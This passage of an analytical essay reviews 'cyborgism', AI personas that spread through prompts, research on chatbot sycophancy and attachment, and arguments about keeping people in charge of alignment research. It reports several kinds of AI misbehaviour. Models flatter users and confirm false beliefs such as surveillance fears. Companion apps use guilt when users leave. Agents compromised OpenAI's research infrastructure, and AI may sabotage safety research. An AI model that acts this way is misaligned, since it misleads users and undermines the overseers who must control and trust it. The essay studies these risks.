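Lopez tried a few seeds on ChatGPT 5 and judged that about half produced the right sort of character. This is decent evidence that prompts can carry a persona between users. Her evidence about the users is weaker. She could study only people who posted publicly and found few transcripts, so she usually couldn't see whether the user or the model had first suggested a project. She lists heavy cannabis use, psychedelics, mental illness and an interest in mysticism among the strongest predictors, but she had no comparison group of other ChatGPT users, and her account can't show how common the pattern was.

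Lopez considers most of the cases parasitic, mainly because the personas reinforced false beliefs. She says that most did not involve psychosis and that some relationships did no apparent harm. A commenter objected that she had said little about what the users believed. The commenter argued that if users thought they were helping a conscious being in trouble, they were acting out of misguided altruism, and calling the persona a parasite explained no more than calling Christianity a text that infects people. Lopez replied that good motives don't settle the matter, because an ant infected by a fungus might also feel happy to spread it. She had left out most of the users' beliefs partly to protect the users from hostile attention, which was considerate but makes her claim of harm hard to check.

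*Persona Parasitology* extends the comparison by arguing that the text pattern is what gets copied, and the persona is only a symptom. A persona could therefore be sincerely kind while the pattern behind it harms people. The essay predicts that personas which get users to post a lot will do more harm than those in private relationships, because a pattern that depends on one long relationship lasts only if the user stays well enough to continue it. It also predicts that distinct strains will develop, and that a phenomenon that still looks uniform in late 2026 would be evidence against strong selection. Nobody seems to have published a check of these predictions.

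A commenter on the essay suggested a simpler cause. Vaguely spiritual text is common in training data and some users find it extremely engaging, so a model trained for approval could easily learn to produce it whenever a conversation turns spiritual.

### Flattery in ordinary use

Companies can measure the milder forms of this problem in their own records. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) started with a million conversations from March and April 2026. In about 38,000 of them, users asked what they should do in their lives. Anthropic then used another Claude model to classify whether the replies were sycophantic, for example by praising too much or giving way when challenged.

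It found sycophancy in 9 per cent of these guidance conversations. The rate was 25 per cent for relationships and 38 per cent for spirituality, which fits the commenter's suggestion. It was 18 per cent when users pushed back and 9 per cent when they didn't, and they pushed back most often about relationships. A common fault was agreeing, from the user's account alone, that the other person was in the wrong. A model helping the woman write to her brother also has only her account, and if it questions that account, she can probably get a more agreeable answer by arguing.

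Anthropic used these findings to train later models. It then gave them the start of real conversations in which older models had been sycophantic, to see whether they would respond differently. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about relationships half as often as Opus 4.6. Anthropic doesn't credit the new training with all of the improvement, because other things had changed between the models. The automated judge could also make mistakes, although staff checked a small sample of its work.

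Sharma and colleagues looked for more serious harm in 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They mostly measured a conversation's potential to distort someone's beliefs, values or actions, whether or not it did so. Severe potential to distort beliefs appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1 per cent of those on software.

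The problem often arose when a user proposed something doubtful, the model emphatically confirmed it, and the user built on the confirmation. Models rarely caused it by inventing facts. In most of these conversations, the distortion grew over time. Some users believed they were under surveillance, and Claude treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof.

The researchers also found that some people sent partners or relatives messages written by Claude and immediately regretted it. Some said "it wasn't me". Signs of people acting against their own values in this way appeared in 0.018 per cent of conversations, and signs of people adopting false beliefs appeared in 0.048 per cent. Both figures are probably too low, because most people who regret a message have no reason to tell the chatbot.

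Most of the emotional attachment in the study was to the AI itself, and only a small part was to characters that users had constructed. The study doesn't report how many people used constructed characters, so this doesn't show that writing a persona is safer. Those people may be a small minority who become attached more easily.

### Trials of attachment and dependence

Records of conversations can't show whether a model's manner makes people attached to it, because people who want company may seek out a warmer model. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five versions of Llama-3.1-70B. They used activation steering to make the versions, which ranged from a cold, formal one to one that joked, confided in people and claimed to have feelings. Each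 person talked to their assigned version for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks.

At first, people found the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Attachment did not fade in the same way. People with the warmer versions reported about 6 points more sadness when conversations ended, and by the end of the month they were more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. The warmer versions did not detectably improve emotional or social health.

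The study classed 23 per cent of all participants as wanting the AI more while liking it less, a pattern associated with dependence. That figure alone is weak evidence, because the study sorted people into four groups by whether their wanting and liking rose or fell, and about a quarter would have landed in each group if both had changed at random. The comparison between versions is better evidence. About one more person showed the pattern for every 23 given a warmer version instead of a colder one, or for every 11 if they also discussed emotional topics instead of politics.

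Attachment peaked at a moderate level of warmth and fell at the highest, where people seemed to find the model excessive. Giving the model a memory of earlier conversations had little effect on most outcomes, which is mildly reassuring for people who keep long notes in their prompts.

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, ran another four-week trial, in which 981 people used ChatGPT every day. Those who spent more time with it were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable at the end, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. But the researchers assigned only the type of conversation and whether it was spoken or typed. They did not assign how much time people spent, so loneliness may have led to heavier use. The trial also had no control group without a chatbot.

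*Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, for about a year. Sustained companionship predicted lower well-being, apparently because people had less contact with other people. Only 439 of the original 1,182 participants answered the second survey. The analysis tried to correct for this, but the others' outcomes are unknown. By contrast, *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites a 21-day trial in which 183 people either chatted daily with an AI companion or played word games. Four weeks after the trial ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming.

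These studies provide little evidence about cyborg practice at its most intense. Participants in the trial by Fang and colleagues averaged just over 5 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged 28, while janus spent hours a day with GPT-3. The trials also didn't involve writing in Loom, where the person edits the other speaker's words. Janus thought this editing made attachment to a character less likely. That is plausible, but it hasn't been tested, and neither has the benefit of seeing several branches.

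### Whose side the persona is on

If a tuned model's persona influences the person using it, it matters who shaped that persona and why. Gwern's *Guardian Angels* (2026) argues that chatbot personas are "deeply misaligned with you, and aligned with their owners". AI companies earn money from subscriptions and advertising, and could earn far more by replacing workers than by making them somewhat more productive. A programmer who has to review the work of ten Claude instances limits how much those instances can do, so a company has an incentive to remove the programmer.

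The clearest support comes from an audit of companion apps cited in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*. It found that five of six apps used emotional manipulation, including appeals to guilt, when people said goodbye. These tactics kept people talking longer, which benefits the company even if it doesn't help the user.

The motive is less obvious with general-purpose chatbots. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a higher share of positive ratings to conversations that could distort their beliefs, values or actions. In a live-chat experiment reported in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), a sycophantic model made people more certain that they were right in a conflict and less willing to repair it. They also trusted the model more and were more likely to use it again. A company that trains on ratings could therefore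 produce a flattering persona just by giving people what they like at the time. Kirk and colleagues tested 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and found that relationship-seeking rose by about one point a year on a ten-point scale.

Anthropic's work on sycophancy partly answers Gwern, because the company identified a behaviour that its users may well enjoy and trained against it. A company may also have a reason to look beyond today's ratings if it wants customers to trust it for years. But Anthropic chose what to measure and used its own model to do the grading, so users still depend on its goodwill. Sharma and colleagues, several of whom worked at Anthropic, also tested a preference model, a program that scores answers during training. Choosing the answers it scored highest barely changed the rate of disempowering ones, which is better than rewarding them but would not remove the problem.

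Gwern proposes replacing the universal assistant with a model trained continually on one person's writing, choices and corrections, so that its decisions come to reflect their values. The person would answer a few hard questions from it each day, and it would otherwise take up as little of their attention as possible. Gwern expects it to cost more than $1,000 a month at 2026 prices. He has founded a company to build it, so he has a commercial interest in the idea. The plan differs from cyborgism because the person decides what is worth doing and leaves most of the work to agents.

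A model built to serve one person could still mislead her. If it learns from the woman's emails that she always blames her brother, it will probably write eight letters that blame him, convincingly in her voice. Gwern wants the model to copy its owner's values and also help her develop them, which it might do through well-chosen questions. It would then have to predict accurately what she will say and also prompt her to consider whether her brother has a point.

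## The safety argument for keeping the person in charge

Gwern is willing to leave most of the work to agents, provided they serve the right person. Kees and janus proposed cyborgism because they did not want to depend on agents at all. They expected that, unless people coordinated to prevent it, a powerful autonomous agent would eventually take control of humanity's future. Their aim in *Cyborgism* was to get as much useful alignment research as possible out of language models before then, without bringing that day closer. They argued roughly as follows:

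1. Powerful autonomous agents are dangerous.
2. Turning a language model into a research assistant means turning it into something close to an agent.
3. A person can supply the direction that a base model lacks.
4. So people can use language models to speed up alignment research without hastening dangerous agents.

The argument is incomplete because a method that speeds up thinking also helps people who are trying to make AI more capable. The method improves safety only if it helps alignment researchers more. Kees and janus knew this, and described their goal as accelerating alignment "differentially", meaning relative to capabilities research.

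### How well the premises hold

Kees and janus mostly assume the first premise. One reader objected that humanity can't lose control it never had, since it doesn't control climate change, pandemics or nuclear weapons either, but those dangers don't make agents any safer. There is now some direct evidence for a modest version of the premise, that agents can cause serious trouble inside the company that built them. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company discovered in July 2026 that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It temporarily shut down a service it used for training and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. The incident doesn't show that a stronger agent could take control of the future.

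The second premise rests on the faults of base models that Kees and janus recast as strengths. Neither a reliable assistant nor an agent can have these faults. Even an oracle, which only answers questions, needs most of them fixed. Developers have to train it to try to answer, and it has to break hard questions into parts and work through them without losing track.

Events have largely confirmed this. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes how the company's staff first copied short pieces of code from chatbots, then used agents that could edit whole files, and now use agents that run code and delegate hours of work to other agents. The shift from assistant to agent took about three years. But this is what companies with enormous budgets did. An alignment researcher who tunes a small model to help with her own notes probably has no measurable effect on when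 dangerous agents arrive.

The third premise is more plausible for base models than for tuned ones, which have tendencies of their own. Nobody has a reliable test of whether the person is still in control. Supplying all the direction also takes time, because a person who has to choose every paragraph can't work faster than she can read.

### Three ways to fail

Kees and janus describe three ways their plan could go wrong, the simplest being that it might not work. They thought that speeding up existing kinds of research would have limited benefit, and hoped that people working closely with models would think in ways nobody had before. They also worried about spending years on tools that nobody used. The reports from early users don't rule out either failure.

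Another danger is that the work might improve AI capabilities directly, because making a system more useful tends to make it more like an agent. Kees and janus illustrate this with a missile. Its designer can improve its accuracy by shaping the body to reduce turbulence and building a launcher that aims more precisely, but only up to a point, because she can't predict every gust of wind. To go further, she can install a computer that corrects the missile's course in flight. This makes the missile much more useful, but it also means the missile does some of the steering.

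Loom's users face the same temptation. Someone who has chosen among continuations for a year has left a record of thousands of choices, and a program trained on that record could make later choices for her. Kees and janus warned that people would want to collect such data and automate the person's part. Gwern's plan to train a model on one person's choices and corrections would do this deliberately.

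Some tools can become more useful without becoming more like an agent, as Wikipedia would, for example, if it were more accurate. Kees and janus wanted to find similar improvements for language models but admitted that these are hard to imagine, because nearly every way to make a system more useful seems to require some agency.

The remaining danger was dual use, which they considered the weakest part of their plan. Tools that help alignment researchers might help capabilities researchers just as much. They hoped that differences between the fields might offer some protection, since alignment research was more verbal and philosophical, while capabilities research relied on trial and error and got quick feedback. They also suggested avoiding public demonstrations and ready-to-use tools, keeping some code private, and abandoning the project if the risks grew too large. But they expected these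 barriers to work least well for the most effective tools, where protection is most needed.

### The bottleneck objection

Readers of the proposal raised a different problem, using a rule from computing called Amdahl's law. Suppose a model speeds up a share *p* of the work by a factor of *s*, and the rest takes as long as before. The whole job then speeds up by

S = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

If a model does 60 hours of a 100-hour project ten times faster, that part takes 6 hours and the other 40 hours don't change. The whole project then takes 46 hours, which is about 2.2 times faster. Even an infinitely fast model would leave the 40 hours, so the project can never go more than 2.5 times faster.

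| Share the model speeds up | Overall, if the model is 10 times faster | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.4 times | 1.4 times |
| 60% | 2.2 times | 2.5 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 100 times |

One reader expected cyborgism to have little effect, and would have been very surprised if it sped up research by even 50 per cent. By the formula, this means the reader doubted that the model could take over more than about a third of the work.

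The table also shows why the missile's designer gives in. Once a model is ten times faster at 60 per cent of a job, making it faster adds little, but giving it another 30 per cent of the job more than doubles the overall speed. A researcher in a hurry therefore has a strong reason to give up more control. Another reader replied that people should build tools to keep humans involved for as long as possible, while accepting that fully autonomous AI would eventually do better.

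One good answer to the objection is that the formula assumes the work stays the same, but a model might suggest an idea that makes most of the 40 hours unnecessary. Kees and janus were counting on that kind of gain. Another good answer is that the limit can be an advantage. As one commenter pointed out, if people slow a human–AI team down, they also slow the damage it can do when its goals go wrong.

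### Demski's case for models that help safety researchers

A year after the proposal, models seemed to be speeding up programming more than AI safety research. In *LLMs for Alignment Research* (2024), Abram Demski wrote that Claude was useful for programming but gave him "garbage" on technical AI safety. This puzzled him because his kind of safety research, like programming, involves turning ordinary language into something formal. He could keep pointing out mistakes in code until it worked, but in discussions of theory Claude agreed enthusiastically, summarised his points and reasoned badly when it tried to add anything.

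Demski had not tested this systematically, and he offered several explanations, including a shortage of training text and the difficulty of the subject. He also noted that models help beginners more than experts, so he might just be a better safety researcher than programmer. But if his impression was right, the consequences are serious. Suppose a model does 80 per cent of the work in capabilities research and 30 per cent in alignment research, and does it ten times faster than a person. Capabilities research then goes 3.6 times faster and alignment research only 1.4 times. One person replied that the gap may be smaller in practice, because many people who work on safety spend much of their time on ordinary programming and mathematics.

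Demski argued that companies should treat it as a safety priority to make models more useful for safety research than for capabilities research. He wanted models that collaborate instead of just taking a request and delivering a result. His brother had once told Bing's chatbot that he was thinking of making a role-playing game, and it produced generic advice before he could describe his idea. A collaborator would have asked what kind of game he had in mind. Demski thought companies preferred autonomy partly because it is easier to train and to imagine, and partly because managers like the idea of pressing a button and getting the code.

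His main proposal was to pair engineers with safety researchers who had research of their own to speed up. He argued that if everyone's approach to alignment is to use AI to speed up alignment research, there is no research left to speed up. The researchers would correct the model in detail. For example, they might highlight a bad sentence, choose or write a rule that would have prevented it, and see how the rule would change other answers before accepting it.

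A commenter asked whether such a collaborator would also appeal to people planning data centres or studying reinforcement learning. Demski replied that feedback from safety researchers would mainly make the model better at safety research, and that the project would keep checking that this was true. He conceded that some of his ideas, such as connecting models to programs that check proofs, would help with other kinds of work too.

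Another commenter worried that a tool that multiplied everyone's work equally would still do harm, because more people work on capabilities than on alignment. Demski agreed. The harm probably comes less from the number of people than from lost time. Suppose that, at the present rate, alignment is ten years from success and dangerous agents are eight years away. Doubling the speed of both shortens these times to five and four years. The agents arrive first either way, but with the tool, governments have four years instead of eight to pass laws and negotiate treaties, which the tool may not speed up at all.

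### What had happened by late 2026

Kees and janus were right that the industry would turn models into agents, but the hope that people could hold this back by preferring other tools has not come true. Agents are in everyday use, and *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) describes AI as increasingly integral to research at the leading companies. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for every day of human work. It also announced that it had built an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

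Agents now do safety research as well. Anthropic gave a team of them the open problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23 per cent of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined running time, for about $18,000. They had far more working hours than the two people, and their result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models. People chose the problem and the scoring, but the agents designed every experiment.

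Kees and janus had wanted cyborgs to do this kind of work. The strategy they opposed, handing alignment research to AI, has since become standard. *Why would AI companies use human level AI to do alignment* lists it as a central part of the plans of Google DeepMind and Anthropic, though its author doubts that companies will spend enough on it when the time comes. Joe Carlsmith, in *AI for AI safety* (2025), supports using AI labour for safety on a large scale but sees serious obstacles, including that people may be unable to evaluate the work and that AI systems may sabotage safety research in particular. His follow-up essay, *Can we safely automate alignment research*, examines how such a plan could fail.

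A preference for keeping people in charge was always a weak restraint on agents, because when one group gives them up, others can still pursue them. Something similar can happen within one company. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models after early evidence that they might have critical hacking abilities. Within a week, the computing power allocated to those models fell by 59 per cent, but researchers moved about 85 per cent of the freed computing power to other models.

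In 2023, Kees and janus expected research agents to be game-changing only briefly before they became an existential threat. Coding agents have been transforming work at the leading companies for at least a year without such a catastrophe. This is some evidence against a very short interval, but the forecast remains open because nobody knows how far off a dangerous agent is.

The bottleneck objection has held up better, since people still limit how fast the work goes. Anthropic itself cites Amdahl's law and reports that code review by its staff has become a new bottleneck. In a survey of 130 of its research staff, the median estimate was that AI had raised their output about fourfold, which the company considers somewhat too high. Under Amdahl's law, a true fourfold gain would require AI to speed up at least 75 per cent of their work. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (2026) argues that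 the main obstacles to alignment research are structural and institutional, in which case more intelligent models alone won't remove them.

People also still direct some of the work. At OpenAI, they set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. Over six months, more than half of the agents' successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. Anthropic tested judgement more directly by showing models the record of a research session up to a decision and asking what to do next. On 129 decisions where the researcher had taken a detour, another model preferred the best model's suggestion to the researcher's 64 per cent of the time. But on 127 decisions where the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were preferred only about 20 per cent of the time, so a good researcher's direction is still valuable.

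### What survives of the argument

The knowledge early users gained has lasted best. Marks and colleagues credit janus, among others, for the ideas in their persona selection model, which they use to give practical advice, such as adding examples of admirable AI characters to training data. This supports janus's claim that close use of a weak model can teach lessons that still apply to much stronger ones. These lessons are also dual-use, because a company that builds leading agents can use them to make better products.

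Janus made a bolder claim about oversight, that "cyborgs are the most powerful human overseers" because they can predict a model's behaviour and notice when it does something odd. This is plausible, and janus did notice odd behaviour early, but nobody seems to have tested whether heavy users of Loom catch more misbehaviour than other careful readers. The volume of work is now a problem too. If agents run for 3.1 days for every day a person works, a full-time checker would have to review each hour of their work in under 20 minutes. Familiarity with models might help an overseer choose which parts to read, which would be more realistic than reading everything.

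Newer projects still aim to strengthen human thinking but no longer require one person to steer one model. In 2025, the Future of Life Foundation's *Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning* offered researchers and builders $25,000 to $50,000 each for 12 weeks of work on tools for reasoning and coordination. Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) describes what such tools might do. One would trace a claim to its source, another would flag sentences that persuade by misleading, and a "guardian angel" would warn people about to do something they might regret. These are designs, so there are no results to judge yet.

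In *AI for human reasoning for rationalists* (2026), Oliver Sourbut calls cyborgism a close relative of using AI to improve human reasoning. He sees cyborgism as a bet on a few people greatly improving their own thinking and perhaps then saving the world, whereas he wants to improve the reasoning of institutions and the public. He advises builders to start by asking which kinds of human reasoning work poorly. He thinks that asking what to have an AI do tends to lead straight to agents, which are only a small part of what software can offer.

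Dual use is a problem here too. Sourbut warns that tools that help people coordinate can also help cartels, and that a group that understands events better than its rivals can use that advantage to gain money and power. He recommends prioritising tools that help honest users more than dishonest ones, much as Kees and janus hoped to find tools that favoured alignment.

Some of these tools could restrain agents more strongly than preference does. Forethought describes a system that would let rivals check that each is keeping an agreement without revealing their secrets. Anthropic says it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same, but that there is not yet a way to check. Kees and janus left most efforts to buy time out of their plan, although they named coordination as the one thing that could change the outcome they feared.
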